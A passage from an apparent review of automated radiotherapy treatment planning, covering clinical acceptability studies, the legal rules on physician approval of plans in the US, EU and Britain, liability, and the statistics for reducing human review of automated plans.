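In *Clinical Acceptability of Automated Radiation Treatment Planning for Head and Neck Cancer*, Olanrewaju, Court and colleagues (2021) used the RPA, MD Anderson's planning tool, to make new plans for 50 patients whom a specialist team had already treated. Fourteen oncologists, each from a different institution, compared the new plans with the originals without knowing which was which. They considered 88% of the automated plans and 78% of the originals usable without edits. They preferred the automated plan in 47% of comparisons and the original in 27%, and rated the two as equivalent in 25%.

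The outside oncologists would have edited 22% of the original plans, even though every one had passed review and been used to treat a patient. So the 12% of automated plans that they wanted to edit weren't necessarily unsafe. The comparison suggests that the software planned about as well as a specialist team. But the software used outlines that the team had already approved, so the study didn't test automatic outlining.

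Results also depend on the reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access* describes another test of the RPA's head and neck plans. One reviewer would have used 40% of the plans unchanged, while the others would have used 76% to 96%. The strictest reviewer accepted 96% when minor edits were allowed. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists found every automated plan acceptable, but one preferred the automated plan to the manual one in 10 of 16 cases and the other in 6.

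The same reviewer can judge a plan differently when the question changes. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three physicians each judged a manual and an automated plan for 20 patients, giving 60 verdicts on each type. In 5 of the manual verdicts and 2 of the automated ones, the physician said the plan could not be approved. On a five-point scale, however, the physicians rated the manual plan "unacceptable" 12 times and the automated plan 4 times. In at least seven manual verdicts, therefore, a physician called a plan unacceptable but would have approved it.

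### ARCHERY: planning alongside normal care

ARCHERY enrolled current patients, whereas researchers running a blinded review can choose which past patients to include. The study tested the RPA on cervical, prostate, and head and neck cancer at six public hospitals, two each in India and South Africa and one each in Jordan and Malaysia. More than 1,000 patients took part, according to King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026).

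None of the trial's patients received an automated plan, though news reports leave this unclear. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), states that patients would receive the manual plan made by the local team. Under the protocol, *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023), local staff outlined the scan, made a plan and treated the patient with it. The RPA drew its own CTV and organ outlines on the same scan and planned from those, but local staff never saw the results. For head and neck cancer, the treating clinician drew the visible tumour for both plans.

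A British quality-assurance group for radiotherapy trials coordinated the assessment. The judges were an international panel of oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience. Two of them independently scored each set of outlines from 1 to 4, and a third settled any disagreement about whether it was acceptable:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | No edits needed |
| 3 | Minor edits, with no major effect on the outcome expected |
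| 2 | A major fault that may reduce the chance of cure or add side effects |
| 1 | A fault of the same kind that the clinical situation made unavoidable |

The dose received a separate score on a similar scale, and a plan passed only if both scores were 3 or 4. Under the protocol, software compares the DVH values with the dose limits, and two reviewers examine the plan only if a value misses its limit. ARCHERY therefore used a form of exception routing for the dose. A plan with a badly placed cold spot could pass if its DVH values met the limits. To measure how often this happened, the panel would also have had to examine a sample of the plans the software passed.

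The researchers presented the first results at ESTRO's 2026 congress in Stockholm. More than 95% of the cervical plans and 85% of the prostate plans met the standard. King's College London reported in June that the head and neck results would follow later in the year. *Fully Automatic Treatment Planning for External-Beam Radiation Therapy* describes an earlier test of the RPA's simpler cervical plans, in which one physician rated 91% acceptable and another rated 88% acceptable.

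The prostate result misses the protocol's target, although King's College London describes it as good enough for routine use. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted the lower confidence limit to be above 90% and thought clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate such as 80%. With the planned 330 patients per cancer type, a result of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 88%, entirely below 90%. A cervical result of 95% would have a lower limit of about 92%, which meets the target.

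Whether 85% is good enough depends on whether an oncologist reviews the plans. By the trial's definition, a failed plan has a fault that may affect cure or side effects. If an oncologist checks each plan and corrects the faults, the software can still save time. Ajay Aggarwal, who led the trial, told ecancer that it cuts planning from many hours spread over several weeks to just over an hour. But if a clinic used every prostate plan without review, about one in seven patients would receive a plan that experts would judge unacceptable.

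The panel didn't score manual plans, so ARCHERY can't show whether or how often they would also have failed. The expected pass rate of 95% came from earlier literature. The trial also excluded patients with metal implants in the treatment area, such as hip replacements, which are common at the age when men usually get prostate cancer. A clinic would need separate evidence for these patients.

### Treating patients with automated plans

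Clinicians have more reason to look for faults when the plan they choose will treat a patient. *Automatic treatment planning improves the clinical quality of head and neck cancer* (Hansen, Bertelsen and colleagues, 2016) covered 30 consecutive patients at Odense University Hospital in Denmark. A dosimetrist made a manual and an automated plan for each patient, starting with the manual plan for half of them and the automated plan for the rest. Three senior oncologists then chose between the two plans at the daily planning conference without knowing which was automated.

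The automated plan was chosen for 29 of the 30 patients, who were then treated with it. The automated plans gave lower average doses to every organ measured, with the largest reduction, 6.5 Gy, in one of the salivary glands. They also halved the dosimetrist's working time, from 64 minutes to 32.

The dosimetrist had fine-tuned all 30 automated plans in this study by hand, although Cardenas, in his debate with Harms, cites the study as evidence that automated plans can succeed at the first attempt. This was partly to bring the average target dose back to the prescription. Tuning was also needed because the dose to the spinal cord or brainstem sometimes slightly exceeded its limit when the target was close by, even though the software's settings allowed no compromise on those organs. In an earlier study without this adjustment, the automated plans covered the target slightly less well than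 the manual ones. The 29 choices are therefore strong evidence for software followed by a little human tuning, but weaker evidence for software alone.

The one exception was a patient with thyroid cancer whose target extended into the chest, so the beams crossed a large volume of lung. The manual plan gave the lung less dose. The software's template listed goals for 13 structures in the head and neck but none for the lung, which probably explains the difference. A score based on the same template would not have shown the problem, but the oncologists could see it by comparing the two plans.

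### The Toronto prostate study

The Odense oncologists chose plans only for patients awaiting treatment. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) compared such choices with choices that would not affect a patient's treatment. The algorithm it tested, at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, finds the most similar patients among 99 earlier prostate cancer cases and uses their plans to infer a suitable dose (University of Toronto, *U of T Researchers Examine Use of AI in Radiation Oncology*, 2021).

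In the first phase, seven oncologists compared automated and human plans for 50 patients who had already finished treatment. In the second, nine oncologists did the same for 50 patients about to begin, and each patient received the chosen plan. The oncologists used the same criteria in both phases and were not told which plan was which.

The table combines the paper's main results with figures from Bassett's *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (2021) and from a conference talk by one of the researchers, reported in UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022). The "better" plan is the one that followed clinical guidelines more closely.

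| Result | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Automated plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Better plan chosen, whoever made it | 85% | 72% |
| Automated plan chosen when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

With 50 patients in each phase, the study's 22-point fall in preference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 39 points, so it was probably real. Acceptability may have fallen too, although the study is often summarised as showing that it held steady. The interval for acceptability runs from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 18, so the study was too small to tell.

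McIntosh and colleagues, quoted in Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, concluded that the main cause was a change in how the treating physicians perceived automated plans. The oncologists could still guess whether a person or software had made a plan, and when they chose the worse plan, their choice was related to where they thought it came from. Two of the nine oncologists accounted for most of the preference for human plans. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Tom Purdie, the study's senior author, offered a milder explanation than open distrust of software. He said that when the two plans were of similar quality, the physicians went back to the kind they had used before.

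The oncologists chose the better plan less often when a patient's treatment depended on their choice, which is the opposite of what closer attention should have produced. According to UroToday, the automated plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases. In the first phase, oncologists chose it in 92% of those cases, or about 74% of all cases. They chose the automated plan in 83% of all cases, so the other 9 percentage points must come from the 20% of cases in which the human plan was better. They therefore chose the better human plan in only about half of those cases, compared with about four fifths in the second phase by the same calculation.

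Once their choices affected patients, the oncologists became less likely to choose the better plan when software had made it and more likely when a person had. This pattern fits a general shift towards human plans better than it fits closer scrutiny or carelessness. The result is rough because the human plan was better for only about ten patients in each phase.

Knowledge of the patient is harder to rule out as an explanation. Neha Vapiwala, an oncologist who was not involved in the study, told Bassett that a plan may look perfect by the guidelines, but a doctor who has seen how similar patients fared might still avoid it. The measure of which plan was better could not take this into account. The oncologist might also have told the human planner about a patient's particular needs, which would favour the human plan. But the preference came mostly from two of the nine oncologists, and it should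 have been more widely spread if knowledge of the patient were the main reason. The panel had also changed since the first phase, which may explain part of the fall.

Preference for automated plans seems to have recovered later. UroToday reports that the hospital then made two automated plans for each of more than 100 patients, and that about 80% of the plans chosen were automated. Greater familiarity with automated plans may have contributed, as may having two of them to choose from.

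For a hospital considering treatment without review, the fall in preference matters less than the plans that oncologists would not accept, because a plan can be a doctor's second choice and still be safe. About seven of the 50 automated plans for patients awaiting treatment (14%) were not acceptable, and without review those patients would have been treated with them. It would help to know why the oncologists rejected each plan and whether software could have detected the fault.

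### Brain tumours and routine use

The same hospital later tested automated planning for brain tumours. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) enrolled 61 patients aged 3 to 81, all prescribed 54 Gy. The treating oncologist usually chose between one automated plan and two manual ones. Oncologists rated 54 of 58 automated plans (93%) and 103 of 110 manual plans (94%) as acceptable, meaning safe and suitable for treatment.

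The oncologists chose the automated plan for 22 patients (36%). It was usually compared with two other plans, so choosing at random would have given about 34%. The oncologists therefore showed no preference either way, even though 36% is lower than the Toronto prostate figures. They may have been partly able to tell the plans apart, since they identified the automated one about half the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing.

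On average, the automated plans gave healthy brain tissue 1 Gy less and the lenses of the eyes about 1 Gy more. Tsang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference in brain dose would matter to patients. They excluded tumours that extended into the eye socket or below the skull, because the model could not make acceptable plans for them. The 93% therefore applies only after someone has excluded the patients the software can't handle. A hospital would still need someone to do this if it removed the final review.

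Larger studies have since examined automated planning in routine care. Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, compared 500 head and neck patients planned by hand at Stanford with the next 500, whose planners used a script. Average doses to many organs were lower in the second group. The maximum dose to the brainstem fell by 3.6 Gy, and the mean dose to the parotid gland on the tumour's side fell by 3.9 Gy. Target coverage was no worse.

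The two groups were treated in different years, so other changes between 2017 and 2023 could have contributed. Planners also checked the beams and goals before the script began optimising, and dosimetrists and physicians reviewed the result. The results include any manual changes they made, but the study does not count them. Kovalchuk and colleagues note that the script has limited ability to account for earlier radiotherapy, a gap that scorecards also have.

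*Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the trial mentioned earlier, tested a faster workflow in which the hospital scans, plans and treats the patient in a single session. The software took an average of 3.5 minutes to make a plan, which a physician and a physicist then reviewed. This shows that review can fit into a very short workflow. But reviewers may be more willing to accept a plan when the patient is waiting for treatment, and the trial had no comparison that could test for this.

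### What "clinically acceptable" has meant

By now the same words have described quite different tests:

| Study | Who judged | What counted as acceptable | Automated plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanrewaju and colleagues | Oncologists from other institutions | Usable without edits | 88% |
| McIntosh and colleagues, second phase | Treating oncologists | Acceptable under criteria fixed in advance | 86% |
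| Tsang and colleagues | Treating oncologists | Safe and suitable for treatment | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues | Treating team | Accepted after one optimisation cycle | 95% |
| van Bruggen and colleagues | Oncologist, planner and physicist together | Accepted after about two hours of manual adjustment | 100% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues (ARCHERY) | Expert panel, with software checking the dose | No major fault in outlines or dose | Over 95% cervical, 85% prostate |

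The 100% acceptance rate in Groningen is the least informative for a hospital that wants to remove tuning. The coverage goal for the lymph node areas at risk was met by 78% of the plans before a planner adjusted them and 88% afterwards. Ten of the 78 final plans still narrowly missed a coverage goal, but the team accepted them. A strict automatic check would have stopped them. Their acceptance shows that a reviewer can waive a goal for a good reason, and that "acceptable" can't simply mean that a plan met every goal.

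Researchers sometimes compare these percentages even though they measure different things. Van Bruggen and colleagues cite 86% acceptability in both the Toronto prostate study and the Eindhoven breast study. The Toronto figure is the share of automated plans that oncologists accepted, while the Eindhoven figure is the share that met every dose goal after planners had made small changes.

ARCHERY's definition is the most useful for deciding whether review can be removed because it separates minor edits from faults that may harm the patient. A department could reasonably do without a reviewer's change that moves 1 Gy from one salivary gland to the other, but not without a correction to a target outline that misses part of the tumour. Hospitals that run their own tests should therefore record what each reviewer changed and how much harm the original plan might have done.

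### Every treated patient had a reviewed plan

In every study that treated patients with automated plans, a clinician accepted each plan first. ARCHERY skipped human inspection of some dose distributions but did not treat anyone with the plans. None of these studies therefore measured what happens to patients when nobody reviews an automated plan.

The number of rejected plans is only a partial substitute for the number with a serious fault. It includes plans that would have done no harm, as the disagreement over already approved plans in the RPA study suggests, and it leaves out bad plans that reviewers accepted. If reviewers overlook a narrow PTV margin, as most of the physicists in Court's experiment effectively did, the plan counts as a success. In a study with a 95% acceptance rate, the share of plans with a serious fault could therefore be above or below 5%.

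Good results may also depend on how the plans are reviewed. In Odense and Toronto, the oncologists had a second plan to compare with the automated one, which made the lung dose in the thyroid case easier to notice. Most departments would not make a full manual plan for every patient, because that would give up the time savings. Their reviewers would see only the automated plan and might find its faults harder to spot.

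### Side effects and tumour control

None of these studies compared side effects or tumour control after automated and manual planning. Kovalchuk and colleagues did not collect toxicity data. van Bruggen and colleagues estimated the risk of complications from the dose but did not report how many patients had them. Aggarwal and colleagues decided not to collect outcomes, partly because the patients would not receive the automated plans and follow-up is difficult in the countries involved. They also did not expect important differences in outcomes if a plan met the standards for outlines and dose, which is plausible but remains an assumption.

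A study of side effects could be small enough to be feasible. At Stanford, the mean dose to the parotid gland on the tumour's side fell from 34 to 30 Gy. The published risk curve behind the Moffitt scorecard implies that this would lower the risk of severe loss of saliva from about 40% to 33%. A trial would need roughly 740 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. This estimate is rough because it applies the curve to an average dose and ignores the other salivary glands. Stanford had 500 patients in each group but no record of their side effects.

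Tumour control would take longer to study, since cancers can return years after treatment. An average could also hide a rare but serious planning fault. Suppose that 20% of tumours return after sound treatment and 60% return when the plan misses part of the target. If software made that mistake in one plan in 100, the overall recurrence rate would rise only from 20% to 20.4%. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would almost certainly fail to detect that rise, which amounts to four more patients with a recurrence in the automated group.

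## Who must approve a plan: law, professional rules and liability

As of December 2026, device and radiation law in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain leaves room for software to replace the planner, but much less room for treating a patient with a plan that nobody has approved. Few of the rules expressly require a physician to examine the finished plan, because their drafters mostly assumed that someone would.

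### United States: software cleared for use with review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats planning software as a Class II (moderate-risk) medical device. Manufacturers usually bring such software to market through 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The FDA (2023) documents for MD Anderson's RPA show that clearance can depend closely on human review. MD Anderson argued that the RPA was equivalent to Eclipse partly because users review and edit the plans from both before treatment. It submitted software tests but no clinical tests. The indications for use require clinics to import every automatic outline and plan into their own planning system "for review, edit, and final dose calculation".

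The 2023 clearance covers head and neck cancer, cervical cancer, breast cancer and brain metastases. It does not cover prostate cancer, which the ARCHERY study also tested. It also assumes that a clinic can still plan without the RPA. Users can't easily edit the RPA's VMAT plans, so if they reject one, they have to delete it and make their own.

Other planning systems have similar conditions. Under its indications for use, RayStation, a widely used system, "proposes" plans and can help deliver them once "authorized intended users" have reviewed and approved them (Innolitics, 2025). The indications for Oncospace list physicists, oncologists and dosimetrists as example users (Innolitics, 2025). Both clearances call for a qualified reviewer but do not require a physician, leaving hospitals, states and professional bodies to choose the profession.

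A manufacturer that wanted to sell a planner for use without review could not rely on this kind of equivalence, because it would be proposing a new intended use. It would probably need a more demanding application with clinical evidence.

A hospital's legal position is less clear. The FDA mainly regulates what manufacturers sell, and federal law stops it from interfering when a practitioner uses a lawfully marketed device for their own patient. A hospital that skipped the RPA's review step would depart from the device's indications for use, but it would not automatically break device law. The protection for practitioners suits an oncologist who decides to use a tool in an unusual way for a particular patient, but it fits poorly when no practitioner looks at the plan.

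A manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change to a cleared device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change is that significant. Alternatively, it can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Neither the December 2025 clearance of RayStation (FDA, 2025) nor the June 2026 clearance of RadOncAI, a newer planner (FDA, 2026), includes a change control plan.

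A hospital should retest its software after an update, whether or not the FDA has reviewed the change, because a new version can miss dose goals more often, as the breast model did in Eindhoven. Clearance of an outlining tool does not cover planning. The FDA category for AI image processing in radiotherapy excludes plan optimisation and algorithms that keep learning in use.

Federal rules have long required an authorised physician to sign a written directive with the treatment site and dose for treatment machines that contain a radioactive source. This signature covers the intent of the treatment, but not necessarily the finished plan. States regulate linear accelerators. Their rules vary and may go further, so a hospital has to check the rules in its own state. Medicare pays for the physician's planning work and for a physicist's weekly consultation. These payments don't make review compulsory,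 but a hospital can't bill for the work unless someone does it.

The strictest American expectations come from professional guidance. The physicists' guideline from the first section calls for both physician and physics review. It is not a statute, but a patient's lawyer would cite it as evidence of what a competent department does.

### Great Britain: duties that only people can hold

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, last amended in 2024, assign duties to people. A practitioner, who must be a registered health professional and is usually the oncologist, has to justify each exposure by deciding that its benefit outweighs its harm. The practitioner then authorises the exposure. Where that isn't practicable, an operator (someone the hospital has entitled to do the practical work) authorises it under the practitioner's guidelines. The practitioner must also ensure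 that each target is planned individually and keep the dose to other tissue as low as reasonably practicable. A medical physics expert must be "closely involved" in radiotherapy.

Software can't hold any of these positions, and the 2024 amendments expressly included it in the definition of equipment. Software can still do the planner's work. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* classes treatment planning as a practical task, so an operator must be responsible for it but doesn't have to adjust the plan by hand.

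It is harder to say whether anyone must examine the finished plan. The regulations require someone to authorise the exposure, and the guidance describes authorisation as a way to show that the exposure has been justified. An oncologist could in principle justify and authorise the exposure before the software makes a plan. But justification includes weighing the harm to the individual patient. For a routine treatment, the written dose limits may indicate that harm well enough. For Harms's patient with interstitial lung disease, the harm depends on how much dose the lungs will have to receive, which nobody knows until the plan exists.

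The Radiotherapy Board's *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* (2020), guidance from the British professional bodies, makes a similar distinction. For simple standard techniques, the practitioner can specify what the plan must achieve and an operator can authorise it under a clear protocol. Where weighing risks and benefits may mean changing the plan, "only a practitioner can approve the plan". The 2024 amendments left the underlying duties in place. British guidance therefore already allows some plans to be used without physician review, but still calls for a trained person to authorise them.

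The Board also says that signing means taking responsibility for a specific task, and considers it wrong to sign without the training or tools to do that task. Most of the physicists in Court's experiment could not reliably tell a wrong PTV margin from a right one, so by this standard they should not sign for margins until they have a better way to check them.

Two official statements rule out unsupervised software in clinical evaluation, which means interpreting the results of an exposure, as when a radiologist reads a scan. The government guidance holds that software for interpreting exposures "cannot be used autonomously", and the NHS's *Complying with ionising radiation medical exposure regulations* states that AI cannot legally replace human decision making. Applying these statements to planning would stretch them beyond their subject. The NHS wording is broad, though, so an English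 hospital would be wise to ask the Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations, before relying on the distinction between evaluation and planning.

### European Union: oversight from August 2028

The British regulations implement a 2013 Euratom directive that also binds EU member states. The directive requires every medical exposure to take place under a practitioner's clinical responsibility, and a medical physics expert to be closely involved in radiotherapy. National laws set the details, so who must sign a plan can differ between, for example, Germany and Italy.

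Planning software needs certification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. An independent assessor, called a notified body, examines the product against the manufacturer's stated purpose. As in the United States, if that purpose includes human review, the certificate does not cover use without it.

The AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

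Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. For remote biometric identification, it normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters evidently knew how to require case-by-case approval, but did not require it for medical devices. A hospital could therefore argue that exception routing is enough if a trained person monitors the system and can stop it. A regulator could reply that a faulty plan can paralyse a patient, and that nobody can override a plan they have never seen. The regulator's argument seems stronger for complex plans than for simple ones.

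This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

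The duty could also become narrower. The same regulation requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection. In those areas, parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, need not apply in full. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the Commission had already proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

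The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are narrower for health data. It isn't clear whether a treatment plan counts as such a decision. If it does, a hospital that removed human review would probably need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law allowing the practice.

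### What the professional societies ask for

*A Joint Estro and Aapm Guideline for Development, Clinical Validation and Reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and Brock, 2024) sets out what the European and American societies expect of AI in radiotherapy. The guideline uses a Delphi process, in which experts settle on positions over repeated rounds, and grades each of 19 statements as recommended or highly recommended. The topics include treatment planning, quality assurance for individual patients, model testing, updates, ethics, and making models available for others to verify. A review, *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy*, identifies model availability, transparency and standardised reporting as the main recommendations.

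These are mostly recommendations for evidence about the software. In the debate from the second section (Cardenas and colleagues), Cardenas cites the guideline for testing before clinical use and quality assurance throughout a system's life, while Harms cites it in arguing that staff must be able to understand when a system fails. Neither uses it to argue for dropping approval. Its recommendations would still help a hospital considering that step, because the hospital needs details of a model's training data and updates to tell which patients the published results apply to. *AID-RT*, from ESTRO's 2023 physics workshop, offers a standard form for recording these details.

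Later statements from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists deal with outlines. *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026) gives consensus recommendations on using outlining software safely, including how to choose a model. In its *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the College notes that the oncologist usually has overall responsibility for treatment but can delegate some of it to physicists, dosimetrists and radiographers in advanced roles. The College expects AI to increase such delegation. The near-term change in Britain is therefore likely to be in which professional reviews the software's work.

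### What the law forbids and what it never foresaw

The legal position depends on how much of the review a hospital wants to remove:

| Arrangement | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tunes the plan and an oncologist approves it | Within the RPA's cleared use | Allowed with suitably certified software | Allowed if an operator answers for the planning |
| A trained non-physician approves standard plans under a protocol | Device clearances may permit it; state rules or professional standards may not | Depends on national law | Accepted in the Radiotherapy Board's guidance for simple standard techniques |
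| Nobody examines the plan | Outside the cleared use of the RPA and RayStation | No express ban in the AI Act, but national law or the software's certificate may rule it out | No express ban, but the practitioner must still ensure individual planning and low doses to healthy tissue |

Some obstacles in the last row are prohibitions. MD Anderson can't market the RPA for unreviewed use under its current clearance, and a British hospital can't appoint software as its practitioner or operator. But the drafters don't seem to have considered a department where an oncologist sets the intent, software makes and checks the plan, and people review only the plans it flags. Whether that department complies depends on how a regulator or judge interprets words such as "ensure" and "oversee".

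A gap of this kind does not give a hospital permission. The British government's guidance says that only a court can give a definitive ruling. The first case would probably reach court after an injury, so a hospital would do better to discuss its design with the regulator beforehand.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose the lung patient from the first section loses the use of both legs because the plan gave the spinal cord 60 Gy. Today, an oncologist would have approved that plan and a physicist would have checked it. A claim would depend on whether they acted as competent professionals should. If they were negligent, the hospital, as their employer, would usually pay. The manufacturer could argue in its defence that its instructions called for a review.

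If nobody reviewed the plan, the patient would argue that the hospital removed a safeguard that professional guidelines treat as a minimum, or that it never properly tested the automatic check. Individual staff could still be liable, including whoever approved the protocol and, in Britain, the practitioner who authorised the treatment. Liability would therefore depend less on one clinician's mistake and more on how the hospital designed its approval process, and a single design fault could produce many claims at once.

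British regulations already make a hospital responsible for its own system. The hospital must study the risk of accidental exposures in radiotherapy, which is a good reason to do the kind of failure analysis that Kisling's group did for the RPA. It must also investigate and report suspected doses that are significantly too high or too low. Someone accused of breaching the regulations can plead due diligence if they took all reasonably practicable steps to comply. The Radiotherapy Board suggests keeping quality-assurance records and up-to-date procedures as evidence. Automatic checks could produce more detailed records than a signature, but the records would help only if the hospital had shown that the checks work.

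The manufacturer's liability depends on what it promised. It has a good defence if the hospital ignored an instruction to review each plan, but not if it sold the software as safe without review. In American cases, selling it that way would also make it harder for the manufacturer to argue that it had warned the physician, whose job was to protect the patient. A 510(k) clearance would not generally protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that patients could sue under state law over a device cleared by that route.

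Vendors can try to shift risk by contract. In *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*, Gallagher (2026) reports that Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology described a recent contract with Anthropic that placed no liability on the vendor. Bilbrey expects such terms to shift risk to practices and clinicians. A clause like this can prevent a hospital from recovering its losses from the vendor, but it doesn't normally bind the patient, who never signed it. The panel was discussing AI in cancer care generally. Another speaker, the oncologist Johnetta Blakely, thought it was unclear whether software makers would be liable.

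Blakely's own rule is that a physician whose name is on an order must make sure the order is right (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026, *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI*). An unreviewed plan would carry either no physician's name or the name of someone who had not seen it.

A new EU product liability directive, due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, will give patients another route to compensation. It counts software as a product, so patients injured by a software defect can claim without proving negligence, and manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract. This could matter most for unreviewed plans, because the patient may be unable to identify any individual who was careless.

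## Setting the threshold and withdrawing review in stages

Before removing any review, a hospital has to choose the highest rate of serious faults it will accept, then work out how many plans it would need to check to show that the software stays below that rate. ARCHERY's definition of a major fault, one that may affect cure or side effects, is a reasonable starting point for defining a serious fault. If an unreviewed plan injured a patient, a regulator or court would ask how the hospital knew the software was safe enough, and a clean record on 50 test patients would be weaker evidence than it sounds.

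### What a clean record proves

Suppose every plan has the same chance p of a serious fault, and a fault in one plan makes a fault in the next no more likely. The chance that n plans in a row are all sound is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

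p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no faults are found in n plans, the upper 95% confidence limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. After 50 plans without a fault, the limit is 3/50, or about 6%. Software that makes a fault in one plan in 20 would still produce 50 plans without a fault about 8% of the time.

To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 consecutive plans without a fault. If one fault turns up, it needs about 4,700 plans in total, and if two turn up, about 6,300. The hospital should write down these totals before it starts, because otherwise the team could keep testing until it got a good result.

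The test also fails a lot of good software. Software with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted level, would have only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean plans. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 74%.

If reviewers overlook faults, 3,000 plans with no recorded fault are weaker evidence than the formula implies. The physicists who reviewed mock charts for Gopan and colleagues found 67% of the planted errors. If reviewers catch serious faults at that rate, 3,000 such plans rule out only fault rates above about 1 in 670. The formula also assumes that faults occur independently, but a wrong default margin affects every plan made after someone enters it.

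A department with 300 suitable patients a year would need ten years to collect 3,000 plans, and it would almost certainly update the software before then. Ten departments of that size could collect them in one year if they shared a software version, a protocol and a definition of a serious fault. Each would still have to test its own settings, because a mistake made while installing the software in one hospital won't show up in the others' results.

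### Sending only flagged plans to a person

With exception routing, the planning software can be less reliable, because an automatic check stops most of its bad plans. The share of all plans that go through flawed is

share of plans that are unacceptable × share of those that the check misses

If 15% of plans are unacceptable, as for ARCHERY's prostate plans, and the check catches 95% of them, then 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of all plans are unacceptable but pass the check, or one patient in 133. To reduce this to 0.1%, the check can miss only 0.001/0.15 = 0.67% of unacceptable plans, so it must catch 99.3%. By the rule of three, showing that it does would require testing it on 3/0.0067, or about 450, unacceptable plans without a miss.

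A better planner makes the check's job easier:

| Plans that are unacceptable | Detection needed to reach 0.1% | Flawed plans needed, with none missed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.3% | 450 |
| 5% | 98% | 150 |
| 1% | 90% | 30 |

It doesn't shorten a test on real patients' plans, though. A hospital has to go through 3,000 plans either to find 450 flawed ones at a fault rate of 15% or to find 30 at a rate of 1%.

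Planting faults is quicker, but then the result depends on which faults the testers choose. Catching 450 versions of the same wrong margin shows only that the check works on that failure mode. If the testers spread the 450 over 15 failure modes, with 30 examples of each, a perfect result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 10% on any one of them. Real faults that reviewers have collected at several hospitals would be better test material, with planted ones to fill the gaps.

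The 0.75% figure also depends on people repairing every bad plan the check flags. In the example, the check correctly flags 14.25% of all plans. If reviewers approve one in 20 of these without repairing it, another 0.7% of all plans will be used with flaws, which nearly doubles the total. False alarms make reviewers more likely to approve a bad plan. If the check also flags 10% of the sound plans, reviewers will see almost 23% of all plans, and more than a third of the flags will be wrong.

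### Today's error rate as the comparison

Human reviewers also miss faults, so a hospital should compare the software's error rate with that of its current process, not with zero. The current rate is hard to find. After the Cleveland Clinic introduced its checking script, potentially serious errors were reported in about 0.1% of plans. Reporting was voluntary, so nobody knows how many more errors reached patients.

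Judgements of plan quality give much higher figures. Oncologists found 6% of the manual plans unacceptable in the Toronto brain tumour study, and outside oncologists wanted to edit 22% of MD Anderson's original head and neck plans. ARCHERY's 15% and Cleveland's 0.1% aren't comparable, because ARCHERY's experts graded outlines and dose, while Cleveland's therapists mostly found mismatches between a plan and its records. So the 150-fold difference doesn't measure the software's risk relative to people's. A fair baseline needs the same panel to grade manual and automated plans by the same definition, without knowing which is which.

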